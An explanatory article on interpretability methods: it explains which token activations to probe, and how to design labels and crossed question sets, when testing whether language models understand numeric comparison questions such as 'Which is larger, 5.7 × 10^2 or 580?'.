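# Which token activations to read when testing whether a language model has understood a comparison question

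## Comparison questions, hidden states and probes

A comparison question gives a language model two quantities and asks which is larger or which is smaller. These questions are a convenient test of whether a model has understood what it reads, because researchers can generate them in bulk and each has one right answer. One way to run the test is to examine the model's hidden states, which are the vectors (lists of numbers) it computes for every piece of the text at every stage of processing. A researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these states which quantity is larger. If the probe succeeds on questions outside its training set, the states carry that information. However, the researcher must first choose which states the probe will read, and that choice limits what its success can show.

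The running example is the question "Q: Which is larger, 5.7 × 10^2 or 580? A:". It comes from *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026), which tested seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions of this form. The first number, a, is 570 in scientific notation, and the second, b, is 580. The mixed notation causes the difficulty, since the models made no errors when both numbers had the same notation. The two numbers are also close, with a log-ratio, log2(a/b), of about −0.025, where 0 means the numbers are equal and −1 means b is twice a.

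### From text to hidden states

A tokeniser first cuts the prompt into tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or digits. Tokenisers differ in how they treat numbers. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied number comparison in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model whose tokeniser splits numbers digit by digit. It splits 580 into 5, 8 and 0, and the last token of 5.7 × 10^2 is the exponent 2.

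The models in question are decoder-only transformers, a design that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in full. The network assigns each token a starting vector and then passes all the vectors through a stack of L layers. Write h(i, l) for the state of token i after layer l. Leaving aside some rescaling, each layer makes two additions to it:

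m(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + Attention[h(1, l−1), …, h(i, l−1)]

h(i, l) = m(i, l) + FeedForward[m(i, l)]

The feed-forward step works on one token position at a time. Attention moves information between positions by taking a weighted sum over the states of several tokens, with weights that the model computes separately for each prompt. Both steps add their output to the vector already at each position, so that vector is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream.

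The attention sum for token i stops at token i. Because of this restriction, called the causal mask, a state can depend only on its own token and earlier ones. In the running example, the state at the exponent 2 can reflect "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10^2" but nothing of 580, at any layer. No state before 580 can encode which number is larger. The mask also applies within a number, so at the 8 of 580 the model has received only 58. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, found in addition problems that the state at a middle digit encodes the number up to that point, so the state at the 3 of 1234 encodes 123. Researchers therefore usually read an operand at its last token. In the running example, "larger" precedes both operands, so their states can reflect it. They could not if the question were "5.7 × 10^2 or 580, which is larger?"

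After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final token, here the colon after "A", into a probability for every possible next token. That position has access to the whole prompt and, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) points out, is the only one from which the model can produce the next token. In the running example, both possible answers begin with the digit 5, so if the tokeniser splits numbers into single digits, the model's choice appears only in the second token of its answer, a decimal point or an 8. Hindupur and colleagues avoided this problem by using pairs with different leading digits.

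### Probes, scores, averages and patches

A linear probe computes a score from one state h:

s = w·h + b₀

Here w is a vector of learned weights and b₀ is a learned constant (unrelated to the operand b). To train the probe as a classifier, the researcher turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b₀ to minimise the logistic loss, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], over many labelled prompts. The language model's weights stay fixed. With the order label, y is 1 when a is larger and 0 when b is larger, so the running example has y = 0. Yuchi and colleagues trained such probes on the last token of the prompt. To read the sizes of the operands, they used the same linear form as a regression that predicts log2 of a number from the state at that number's last token.

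Accuracy is one measure of a classifier. Another is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one:

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻)

An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) notes that AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it can disagree with accuracy, which does. For example, a probe that gives p = 0.9 to every prompt where a is larger and p = 0.6 to every prompt where b is larger has an AUROC of 1. But with a cut-off of 0.5 it predicts that a is larger every time, so its accuracy on a balanced set is 50%.

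A linear probe takes one vector, while a prompt of T tokens yields T vectors at each layer. Mean pooling reduces them to one by averaging:

h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T)/T

According to Agarwal, published work on steering models through their internal states typically uses either this average or the final token without testing alternatives.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a state. It does not show that the model uses it, a limit that Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge in their own work. Patching addresses the second question by replacing a state in one run of the model with the state from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the procedure as three passes through the model, which carry over to the running example as follows. The researcher runs the prompt with 5.9 × 10^2 in place of 5.7 × 10^2, so that a is now the larger, and saves the state at the exponent after some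 layer. The second pass runs the original prompt and records the answer. The third runs the original prompt again with the saved state in place of its own. If the answer moves from 580 to the first number, that state carried something on which the answer depends. In symbols, the patched state is

h′ = h + PPᵀ(h_saved − h)

where the columns of P are the directions to replace, at right angles to each other and of length one. If P is the identity matrix, the patch replaces the whole state.

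The direction of the swap also matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes patches that restore a behaviour in a run that lacks it from patches that break it in a run that has it. A patch can also transfer something unexpected. Hindupur and colleagues took states from a run in which the model was asked for the maximum of 60 and 10 and put them into a run with 3 and 10. The model then answered 3, not 60, because the patch had transferred the position of the maximum rather than its value.

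### Four meanings of "understood"

Saying that a model has understood the running example could mean any of four things. The causal mask determines the earliest token whose hidden state could reflect each one.

| What the model has done | In the running example | Earliest token that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded the size of each operand | About 570 and about 580 | The exponent 2 for a; the final 0 for b |
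| Computed their order | b is larger | The final 0 of 580 |
| Registered which relation the question asks for | Larger, not smaller | The word "larger" |
| Given the right answer | 580 | The colon, where the answer starts |

Even if the state at the exponent encodes roughly 570 and the state at the final 0 encodes roughly 580, the model may not have compared them. If a researcher reads both sizes with a probe and subtracts one from the other, the researcher has made the comparison, not the model. The subtraction would also be unreliable for this pair, because the best size probe that Yuchi and colleagues trained on Mistral-7B had a median relative error of about 2.3%, and 580 exceeds 570 by less than 1.8%.

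Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) report a behavioural parallel in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*. They asked ten models for figures such as the lengths of rivers, and separately asked which of two rivers is longer. The models' own figures implied the right ranking substantially more often than their direct choices did. Because the study used only outputs, it does not show whether the models never computed the order or computed it but answered on some other basis.

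A model can work out which of two numbers is larger without registering whether the question asks for the larger or the smaller. If "smaller" replaces "larger" in the example, the right answer changes from 580 to 5.7 × 10^2, but a model that compared the numbers and ignored the adjective would print 580 both times. Questions that only ask for the larger number cannot expose this failure, and both Yuchi and colleagues and Hindupur and colleagues asked only for the larger number or the maximum. Lehmann and colleagues used a design better suited to detecting it. They gave the model each pair in twelve prompts: three wordings that ask for the highest value and three that ask for the lowest, each with the two items in both orders.

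A model may also represent the sizes, the order and the relation and still print "5.7 × 10^2". Probes on the models studied by Yuchi and colleagues recovered the order far more often than the models stated it, and *Causal Tongue-Tie* reports a similar gap on questions about the direction of cause and effect. Position bias is one possible reason. When its prompt contained one worked example, Llama-2-7B always chose the option in the same position as that example's right answer.

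A model can also answer correctly without any of the other three. A model that always prints the second number gets the running example right, because the larger number comes second. So does a model that ignores the exponent and compares 580 with 5.7. Changing the first operand to 5.9 × 10^2 would make both shortcuts fail. Real models do use such cues. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, posed questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" and tried to predict the models' preferences. For Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, coarse cues about which numeral is larger and which unit is larger predicted the preferences better than the two lengths on a common scale did. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the unit cue alone happens to give the right answer.

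### Choosing among T × L states

A model with L layers produces T × L hidden states for a prompt of T tokens. Hindupur and colleagues use a two-number prompt of 36 tokens and a model with 28 layers, so there are 1,008 states, each with 3,584 dimensions. Only three of the 36 positions have access to both complete numbers: the last digit of the second number, the word "is" and the closing space. So at most 3 × 28 = 84 states can encode the order of the two complete numbers.

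The choice of state decides which of the four claims a probe can test. At the last token of a, a probe can test for the size of a and for the relation, but not for anything that involves b, whatever questions are used. At the last token of b, it can also test for the order. At the end of the prompt, all four may be present and hard to tell apart. Hindupur and colleagues' model correctly answered every pair of different two-digit numbers. On those prompts the order label always matches the answer the model is about to give, so a probe at the last token could score perfectly by reading either one. More varied questions can separate the order from the answer.

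The candidate features differ in how they draw on these states:

- Mean pooling gives every token equal weight, including those that come before b.
- An attention probe learns the weights instead; in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) the weight of a token grows with exp(q·y), where q is a learned vector and y is the token's state after a small additional network.
- The last-token feature is the state at the colon, and a variant averages the last few tokens of the prompt.
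- The difference feature is the state at the last token of one operand minus the state at the last token of the other, within the same prompt.
- A summary token has little content of its own, as with the question mark after 580, but its state may gather information from the tokens before it.

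## Where the comparison happens inside the model

The causal mask determines the earliest token at which a model could compare two numbers, but not where a given model actually compares them. Researchers locate the comparison by patching or shifting the model's states. For prompts that contain both operands, their results suggest that it happens at the last token of the second operand, in the middle layers.

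### Earlier circuit and subspace studies

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced a comparison through GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. They gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and measured how much more probability it assigned to endings above 32 than to the rest. Several attention heads, units that each take a weighted sum over earlier tokens, carried the start year to the final token. There the last four feed-forward steps raised the scores of later years. When the researchers gave these components the real sentence and the rest of the network a sentence whose start year ended in 01, the model kept 89.5% of its original performance. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, later split heads and feed-forward steps into smaller directions, on this task and two others, and concluded that one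 component can carry out several functions at once.

Hanna and colleagues' prompt contains only one complete year, and the model supplies the other as its next token, so GPT-2 could not have made the comparison before the end of the prompt. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, used questions with two operands, such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi, where the model must recall both years. They trained a regression on the state at the last token of each name, and it explained over 80% of the variance in birth years. They then shifted the state at the last token of the second name along the regression's first component. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this changed answers about birth and death years more often than a random shift did. The gap was smaller for latitudes, where the model's accuracy was already close to chance. Their measure counts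 any change of answer, even one in the wrong direction, so the evidence depends heavily on the comparison with random shifts.

### Distributed alignment search

El-Shangiti and colleagues chose their direction because it predicted a year, and a direction that predicts well need not be one that the model uses. Distributed alignment search starts from the effect on the answer instead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as a form of patching in a transformed basis: it replaces only the part of a state that lies along certain directions, and it learns which directions those are. To search for the size of a at one token and layer, a researcher would proceed as follows:

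1. Build pairs of prompts that differ only in a, such as one with 99 and 61 and one with 12 and 61. Save the state from the first prompt.
2. Start with an arbitrary direction P and run the second prompt with the saved state patched in along P only.
3. Work out which answer the model should give if P carries the size of a, and compute the loss between the model's output and that answer.
4. Adjust P by gradient descent to reduce the loss over many pairs, while the model's weights stay fixed.
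5. Apply the finished P to new pairs and count how often the model gives the predicted answer.

The share in the last step is called interchange intervention accuracy. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) defines it more generally as how often a network and a proposed algorithm agree after matching interventions on both.

The researcher must also decide how many directions to search for, which takes manual trial and error, as *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) points out. A more serious problem is that the search can select any direction that changes the answer as predicted, including one that works by a shortcut. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the method, the search found what looked like a representation of whether one word entails another, but it could be broken down into representations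 of the words' identities. Similarly, a direction that appears to represent the order of two numbers might represent only the numbers themselves.

### Comparing two numbers

Hindupur and colleagues combined this search with ordinary patching to work out how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds the larger of two numbers. Their prompt gives one worked example, followed by text such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is". To map the states, they ran 1,000 random pairs of two-digit numbers, each in both orders. They fitted directions on 128 patching examples and scored them on 400 others. They used 128 because a fit on 16 examples had reached 100% on its own training data but only 68.8% on new examples.

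Patches in this task transfer the position of the maximum, so a patch from the prompt with 99 and 61 into the prompt with 12 and 61 succeeds if the answer changes from 61 to 12.

The algorithm begins at the last digit of a. In the state after layer 13, the model represents the size of a along a single direction, u. Although the states for different numbers form a curve, replacing only the component along u produced the predicted answer in 94% of examples, while replacing the whole state at that token did so in only 7.2%. A failed whole-state replacement is therefore weak evidence that a token's state lacks the number.

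Next, one attention head in layer 14 copies the size of a to the last token of b. From that token, the head attends to a whatever its value, and it writes the size along a new direction, v1. The size of b already lies along another direction there, v2. Leaving out everything unrelated to the comparison, the state is now

x = v1·f1(a) + v2·f2(b)

where f1 and f2 rise with the numbers but need not be straight lines. The directions v1 and v2 are almost at right angles, with a cosine of −0.08, so the two sizes form a plane with one axis for each number. Before the copy, a's direction u overlaps more with v2, which matters for any method that subtracts one operand's state from the other's.

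For v2, Hindupur and colleagues used the direction along which the states vary most. They also tried distributed alignment search, but the direction it learned partly encoded the outcome of the comparison instead of the size of b, a kind of shortcut that is a risk with this method.

At this stage the model has brought the two sizes together, but it has not yet carried out the main comparison. A linear probe could already recover the order. Suppose that v1 and v2 have length one and are exactly at right angles, and that f1 and f2 are the same function f. A probe with weights w = v1 − v2 then gives

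w·x = f(a) − f(b)

which is positive whenever a is larger. Hindupur and colleagues confirm that a straight line separates the two orders on this plane. A probe that succeeds at the last token of b may therefore be doing the subtraction itself.

The model makes the comparison in its feed-forward steps. Each step in this model has 18,944 units, called neurons, which take two weighted sums of the state, g·x and c·x, and output

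n(x) = (g·x)·σ(g·x)·(c·x)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). When g·x is well below zero, the output is close to zero, so a neuron responds only in part of the plane, which means only for certain ranges of a and b. In layer 14, some neurons detect that the numbers fall within a range and others compare them within one. Neurons in layer 15 combine these local results into a comparison that holds for all two-digit numbers, with a positive output when b is larger and a negative one otherwise. Out of 37,888 neurons in the two layers, Hindupur and colleagues identified 12, six per layer, that matter for both operands. When they patched the plane but held these 12 at their unpatched values, the patch lost much of its effect.

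The layer-15 neurons write their result to a single direction, which then encodes the position of the maximum. The table gives Hindupur and colleagues' intervention accuracies, scored on the first digit of the answer. Every patch except u is at the last token of b.

| What the patch replaces | Examples that change a | Examples that change b |
|---|---|---|
| u, after layer 13, at the last token of a | 94.0% | Not tested |
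| v1, in the output of the copying head | 46.0% | 0% |
| v1, in the layer-14 state before the feed-forward step | 71.0% | Not tested |
| v2, after layer 13 | 0% | 79.0% |
| The plane of v1 and v2, before the layer-14 feed-forward step | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| The whole state after layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |
| The single direction after layer 15 | 100% | 65.5% |

Patching the plane, which is two dimensions out of 3,584, works almost as well as patching the whole state. The direction in the last row, fitted on examples that change a, controls every answer in those examples but only about two thirds of the answers when b changes.

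Scoring on the first digit also hides a side effect. When the researchers transferred the whole state after layer 14 and scored the full number, the score fell from 98.5% to 11.5%. In one example, the saved state came from a run with 71 and 89, and the patched run had 71 and 52. The model chose the second position but answered 59, taking the 5 from 52 and the 9 from 89. The state at the last token of b therefore holds both the order and the last digit, and a probe there could pick up either.

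El-Shangiti and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but on comparing birth years. Their shifts at the second name stopped changing the answer at about layer 16 of 28, just after the layers where Hindupur and colleagues locate the comparison. This is a rough check, because even with the best prompt the model answered only 58% of the birth-year comparisons correctly. Hindupur and colleagues also caution that their patches show which parts are sufficient to change the answer, so the model might still compare the numbers by another route if those parts were missing.

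### Comparing three numbers

With three numbers, the same model computes a yes-or-no flag at the second and third numbers for whether that number is the largest so far. For 40, 70 and 20, the flag is yes at 70 and no at 20. The flag at 20 does not indicate which earlier number is larger. At the third number, the model also computes whether the first number is the maximum, but patching the size of the second number there had little effect.

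The final token of the prompt combines these results. An attention head in layer 20 attends mostly to the largest number and copies its flag. Hindupur and colleagues found that two directions of the layer-20 state at the final token encode the position of the maximum, and patching those two directions had as much effect as patching the whole state. They suggest that the model might find the answer by checking the flags from last to first and stopping at the first yes, but they did not test this.

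The evidence here is weaker than for two numbers, because most patches were too weak to change the answer. The researchers instead measured how far each patch moved the model's scores:

position recovery = (D_patched − D_unpatched) / (D_source − D_unpatched)

D is the score of the answer the patch should produce minus the score of the answer the model gives without the patch. D_source is the value of D in the run that supplied the state. With the whole state patched at the final token, average recovery rose most at layer 20, from 0.09 to 0.55.

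The best token to train a probe on therefore depends on the number of operands. With two numbers, the flag at b is enough to determine the answer, because if b is not the maximum then a is. With three, no operand's token is known to hold the full answer, so the final token is the better choice.

### Quantities with units

Measurement units make the task harder, because the model must combine each numeral with the size of its unit. Sasaki and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on lengths and masses. They measured how close a comparison is with the Quantity Margin:

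QM = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s(u₁) − log s(u₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the numerals, and s(u) is the size of a unit relative to a base unit such as the metre. The margin is the log-ratio in base 10 instead of base 2. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, it is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0, or about −0.04. The minus sign means the second length is larger, and the small value means the two are close. In every model and every set of units, accuracy fell as the margin approached zero.

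To find out what the answers depend on, Sasaki and colleagues trained surrogate models, which are simple regressions that predict how strongly a language model prefers the first quantity over the second from a chosen set of features. If the features capture what drives the preference, the surrogate explains most of the variance (R² near 1). The reported results are for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. Close pairs are those with a margin between −0.2 and 0.2, where one length is at most about 1.6 times the other.

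| Features in the surrogate | R², all pairs | R², close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity Margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact difference in numerals and in units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

In both 110 cm against 1.2 m and 130 cm against 1.2 m, the first length has the larger numeral and the second has the larger unit, but 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m and 130 cm is longer. A model that used only which numeral is larger and which unit is larger would choose the same position both times and get one pair wrong. If it converted the lengths to metres, it would compare 1.1 with 1.2 and 1.3 with 1.2, and get both right.

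The margin scores low on close pairs partly because it hardly varies there, so it cannot explain much variance. The main results also leave out a surrogate based on the sign of the margin, which would predict the answers of a model that converted units exactly. But such a model would not lose so much accuracy near the boundary, and the coarse cues still explain about three quarters of the variance there. Sasaki and colleagues therefore conclude that the models combine cues about numerals and units, and that exact conversion alone does not account for their answers.

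They then used distributed alignment search to test whether these cues affect the output. They took the difference in numerals from one prompt and the difference in units from another, inserted both into a third, and checked whether the answer matched the sum of the two differences. The effects were strongest around the last token of the second unit. At that token in Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy ranged from 87.9% at layer 8 to 93.9% at layer 16, compared with 50% by chance. Interventions that treated each length as a single value on a common scale also scored above chance, but lower at every layer reported.

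These interventions support only part of the conclusion. The exact differences sum to the Quantity Margin, so the predicted answer in each test follows the correct rule. The result indicates that the states keep numeral and unit differences separate, but the evidence that the model combines them coarsely comes from the surrogates. Sasaki and colleagues say that their methods do not identify a unique mechanism.

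They also tried a second wording on masses, in which "which is heavier?" follows the two quantities. Interventions on numeral and unit differences at the second unit still did better than the alternatives. The model reads the second unit before it reads whether the question asks for the heavier or the lighter quantity, so these cues can be present before the model reads the relation.

The surrogate results suggest that a model can get most pairs right without putting the two quantities on a common scale, because the coarse cues usually agree with the true order when the quantities are far apart. So neither a correct answer on such a pair nor a probe that recovers the order shows that the model worked out both sizes. "Understood" would then mean only that the model weighed cues that tend to give the right answer. This conclusion is limited to immediate answers, since a reasoning model from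 the same family often wrote out the conversion correctly before it answered.

We don't yet know whether the same is true of 5.7 × 10^2 and 580. The exponent works much like a unit, and a model could treat it as a separate cue. Yuchi and colleagues trained one probe on both notations, and it predicted log-sizes in Mistral-7B with an R² above 0.998, which suggests a common scale. But a probe trained only on ordinary notation reached just 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation reached 0.34 on ordinary notation. The model may encode size differently in each notation, and the jointly trained probe may have found a direction that happens to suit both.

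### What each token can hold

Applying these findings to the running example is an extrapolation. The evidence for the step-by-step algorithm comes from one model, one prompt wording and two-digit numbers at least 10 apart. Sasaki and colleagues intervened on six models from two families, and El-Shangiti and colleagues on three models. Yuchi and colleagues relied on probes and a single prompt wording. None of the interventions used scientific notation. Sasaki and colleagues asked for the smaller quantity when they measured accuracy, but not in their interventions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made no errors on two-digit pairs, while the seven open models that Yuchi and colleagues probed were right only 50% to 70% of the time on mixed notation.

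When the model reaches the final 0 of 580, the number could still continue, as in 5800 or 580.5. The question mark is the first token that shows b has ended, so a model might delay part of the comparison until that token.

The middle column of the table follows from the causal mask alone, and the right-hand column comes from experiments on similar prompts. Most of the tokens cannot reflect both numbers, so averaging activations over the whole prompt is a problem.

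| Token in the running example | What its state could reflect | What experiments on similar prompts found |
|---|---|---|
| "larger" | The relation | No direct test |
| The 7 of 5.7 | The relation; 5.7 without its exponent | The number so far, in addition problems |
| The exponent 2 | The relation; all of a | The size of a, which Yuchi and colleagues read with a probe and Hindupur and colleagues changed by patching |
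| "or" | The same as at the exponent | No specific finding |
| The 5 and 8 of 580 | The relation; all of a; b as far as 5 or 58 | The number so far, in addition problems |
| The final 0 of 580 | The relation; both numbers; their order | The size of b, a copy of the size of a, and then the order, in layers 14 and 15 of 28 (Hindupur and colleagues); with units, the strongest effects of numeral and unit cues (Sasaki and colleagues) |
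| "?" and "A" | All of the above, and that b has ended | No specific finding |
| The final colon | All of the above, and the answer that the model is about to give | The order, which Yuchi and colleagues read with a probe; with three numbers, the combined result in layer 20 of 28 (Hindupur and colleagues) |

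## Choosing labels and building the test questions

The state at the final colon may reflect the sizes, the order, the relation and the answer together. A probe uses whatever predicts its labels, so a good score doesn't show which of these it used unless the labels and questions distinguish them.

### Three labels

For a question with operands a and b, a researcher can define three labels:

- The order label is 1 if a > b and 0 otherwise.
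- The required-option label is 1 if the first option is the right answer and 0 if the second is.
- The correctness label is 1 if the model chooses the right option and 0 if it chooses the wrong one.

The required-option label is the same as the order label when the question asks for the larger number, and the opposite when it asks for the smaller. The last column of the table is for a model that compares the numbers correctly but ignores the adjective, so it always answers 580.

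| Question | Order | Required option | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is larger, 5.7 × 10^2 or 580? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Which is larger, 580 or 5.7 × 10^2? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Which is smaller, 5.7 × 10^2 or 580? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Which is smaller, 580 or 5.7 × 10^2? | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each label suits a different meaning of "understood". The order label tests whether a state contains the order of the numbers. The required-option label tests whether the model has also registered the relation and combined it with the order. The correctness label tests whether the states contain a sign that the answer will be right. The output alone is enough to check whether the answer was right. Testing whether the states contain the size of each operand requires a regression probe.

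A probe could also try to tell "larger" questions from "smaller" ones, but it would succeed on any state that retains the identity of that word. The required-option label is more demanding. Suppose a state holds the order o and the relation r along separate directions, each with the value +1 or −1. A linear probe then computes

s = αo + βr + γ

The first option is right when o and r have the same sign. For a perfect score, s must be positive for (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and adding those two conditions gives γ > 0. It must also be negative for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which gives γ < 0. No linear probe can satisfy both, so the best one gets three of the four cases right. A linear probe can compute the order by subtracting one size from the other, but it cannot compute the required option if the state represents order and relation only separately. A perfect score on the required option is better evidence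 than a perfect score on the order that the model combined its inputs. It is not proof, because a state with thousands of dimensions may contain incidental mixtures of order and relation.

In studies that ask only for the larger number, such as those by Yuchi and colleagues and Hindupur and colleagues, the order label and the required-option label are identical, so a probe cannot distinguish them.

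Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, show why the difference matters. They used statements instead of questions, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", with 1,980 containing "larger" and 1,980 containing "smaller". A statement's truth corresponds to the required option in a question. They plotted the states at the full stop along the two directions of greatest variation. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller", as expected if the most prominent feature were the order of the numbers. In LLaMA-2-70B, a common direction separated true from false statements in both sets, as expected if that feature were truth. With "larger" statements alone, the two models would have looked alike. The plots show only the most prominent features, so the 13B model may also represent truth, but less prominently.

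Training on both kinds of statement improved the average accuracy of Marks and Tegmark's probes on other true-or-false datasets. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports a similar result for negation, outside comparison tasks. A direction trained on affirmative statements about cities also worked for affirmative statements about science, but not for negated statements.

### A crossed set of questions

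The four questions in the table are the core of a crossed design, in which each version of one factor appears with each version of the others. For every pair of numbers, the researcher varies:

- which number comes first
- whether the question asks for the larger or the smaller
- whether the relation comes before or after the numbers
- which number is in scientific notation

This makes 16 prompts per pair, so 500 pairs give 8,000 prompts, the size of Yuchi and colleagues' training set. A model that always names the second option, or always names the larger number, scores exactly 50% over the whole set.

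Showing each pair in both orders, as Hindupur and colleagues did, balances the positions. It does not stop a probe from guessing the order from a alone, because a large first number is usually the larger of the two. If both numbers come at random from the same range, a probe that knows only whether a lies in the upper half of that range predicts the order with about 75% accuracy. If it knows the exact size of a, its AUROC is about 0.83. To remove this clue, the researcher can give each starting number n one larger and one smaller partner at the same distance:

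partners of n: n × 2^ρ and n × 2^(−ρ)

For n = 570 and ρ = 0.025, the partners are about 580 and 560. If the starting numbers are spread evenly on a log scale over several orders of magnitude, the size of a gives almost no clue to the order, except near the ends of the range.

Researchers can also use the distance ρ to control how many close comparisons the set contains. Among random pairs of numbers with the same number of digits, only about 8% have a log-ratio between −0.1 and 0.1, meaning they differ by less than about 7%. These pairs are the hardest. Even with five worked examples in the prompt, the open models that Yuchi and colleagues tested answered them at about chance level, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini were right 75% to 85% of the time. Comparisons based on sizes read by regression probes were also no better than chance when the absolute log-ratio was below 0.2. Their accuracy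 began to fall once the absolute log-ratio dropped below 1, the point where one number is twice the other. It would therefore be sensible to divide the pairs into bins with edges at 0.1, 0.2 and 1, put equal numbers of pairs in each, and score each bin separately.

Choices made for other reasons can remove the hard cases from the test. Hindupur and colleagues' pairs had different leading digits and were at least 10 apart. Even a pair as close as 89 and 99 has a log-ratio of about 0.15 in absolute value, so the bin for the closest pairs would be empty. The first digits also determine the answer to every comparison, so a model could get all of them right without using the second digits.

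Surface cues need the same attention. Each row of the next table gives a pair of numbers for which a cue points to the wrong number, and another pair, about as close together, for which it points to the right one.

| Cue | Cue is wrong | Cue is right |
|---|---|---|
| More digits | 9.11 and 9.8 | 9.11 and 8.5 |
| Larger numeral, ignoring the exponent | 5.9 × 10^2 and 580 | 5.7 × 10^2 and 580 |
| Larger first digit | 9.1 × 10^2 and 2300 | 9.1 × 10^2 and 360 |
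| Larger unit | 130 cm and 1.2 m | 110 cm and 1.2 m |

The cues overlap, so a test set needs many pairs of each kind. For 9.1 × 10^2 and 360, for example, comparing the first digits gives the right answer, but comparing the numerals 9.1 and 360 does not. The table includes units because Sasaki and colleagues found that models combine cues about numerals and units instead of relying on exact conversion alone.

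Digit count is an especially easy cue to pick up. When Zhu and colleagues trained size probes on the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the predictions fell into bands by number of digits, and only later layers separated numbers of the same length well. In *Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs*, Singhvi (2025) calculated the direction from the average "No" state to the average "Yes" state in Gemma-2-2B-IT for several kinds of number pair. Most of the directions were similar, with cosines above 0.85, but for integers of different lengths the cosine was about 0.6. Singhvi attributes this difference to the model using length as a shortcut.

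### Placing the relation after the numbers

Half of the prompts should put the relation last, as in "5.7 × 10^2 or 580, which is larger?", so that the states at the operands cannot reflect it. Changing "larger" to "smaller" then leaves every earlier state unchanged, so an order probe that succeeds at the final 0 of 580 must be reading information that does not depend on the relation. When "larger" comes first, the state at that token might instead encode that 580 is the answer.

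This wording also provides a check on the experiment. At the final 0, each state appears twice in the data for a required-option probe, once labeled 0 and once labeled 1, so the probe's accuracy must be exactly 50%. Any other score indicates a mistake, such as reading a token after the relation.

The drawback is that nothing in the prompt calls for a comparison until the question. If the order is missing from the activations at the final 0, the reason may be that the task did not require it yet. Opening the prompt with "Compare these two numbers" introduces the task earlier without revealing the relation.

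### How answer bias affects the correctness label

Singhvi's figures show how a probe can predict whether a model will be right without detecting anything about the quality of its answer. He asked Gemma-2-2B-IT 500 questions of the form "Is {a} > {b}?" for each of six kinds of pair, and allowed only "Yes" or "No" as the answer. Every question uses ">", so "Yes" is correct exactly when the order label is 1.

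The final column of the table gives the AUROC for predicting correctness from the order label alone, calculated from Singhvi's counts and rounded percentages.

| Kind of pair | Right when the answer is "Yes" | Right when the answer is "No" | AUROC of order for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimals, equal length | 100% of 236 | 5% of 264 | 0.97 |
| Decimals, different lengths | 100% of 254 | 15% of 246 | 0.94 |
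| Integers, equal length | 99% of 233 | 74% of 267 | 0.75 |
| Integers, different lengths | 99% of 245 | 71% of 255 | 0.77 |
| Strings, equal length | 27% of 252 | 76% of 248 | 0.25 |
| Strings, different lengths | 13% of 268 | 85% of 232 | 0.14 |

On decimals of equal length, the model almost always says "Yes". A probe that reads only the order of the numbers could therefore predict that the model is right when a is larger and wrong otherwise. Its predictions would be correct for all 236 "Yes" items and about 251 of the 264 "No" items, or 97% of the total. A researcher could easily mistake this accuracy for evidence that the model knows when it is wrong.

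The bias is weaker for integers, and for strings the model favours "No" instead. If the states encode the order of strings the same way as the order of numbers, a correctness probe that had learned only the order of decimals would rank the string items backwards. Singhvi's study covers one small model and took about 15 hours of research, but any model with so strong a bias would have the same problem, because it follows from the arithmetic.

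Adding questions of the form "Is {a} < {b}?" would keep correctness from following the order label, but a model that always says "Yes" would still be right exactly when the required answer is "Yes". The researcher therefore has to compare right and wrong answers among questions with the same order, relation and required answer. The equal-length decimals do not allow this, because the "Yes" items have no wrong answers and the "No" items have only about 13 right ones.

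Position bias causes the same confusion. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B nearly always named the second number in Yuchi and colleagues' test, so they were almost always right when b was larger and wrong when a was larger. Probes on these models recovered the order with 98.4% and 96.4% accuracy. A probe trained to predict correctness from the same states could have scored almost as well by reading the order and reversing it. Such a probe would be wrong almost every time on Llama-2-7B if the researcher swapped the two numbers in the worked example, because that model's choice follows the position of the example's right answer.

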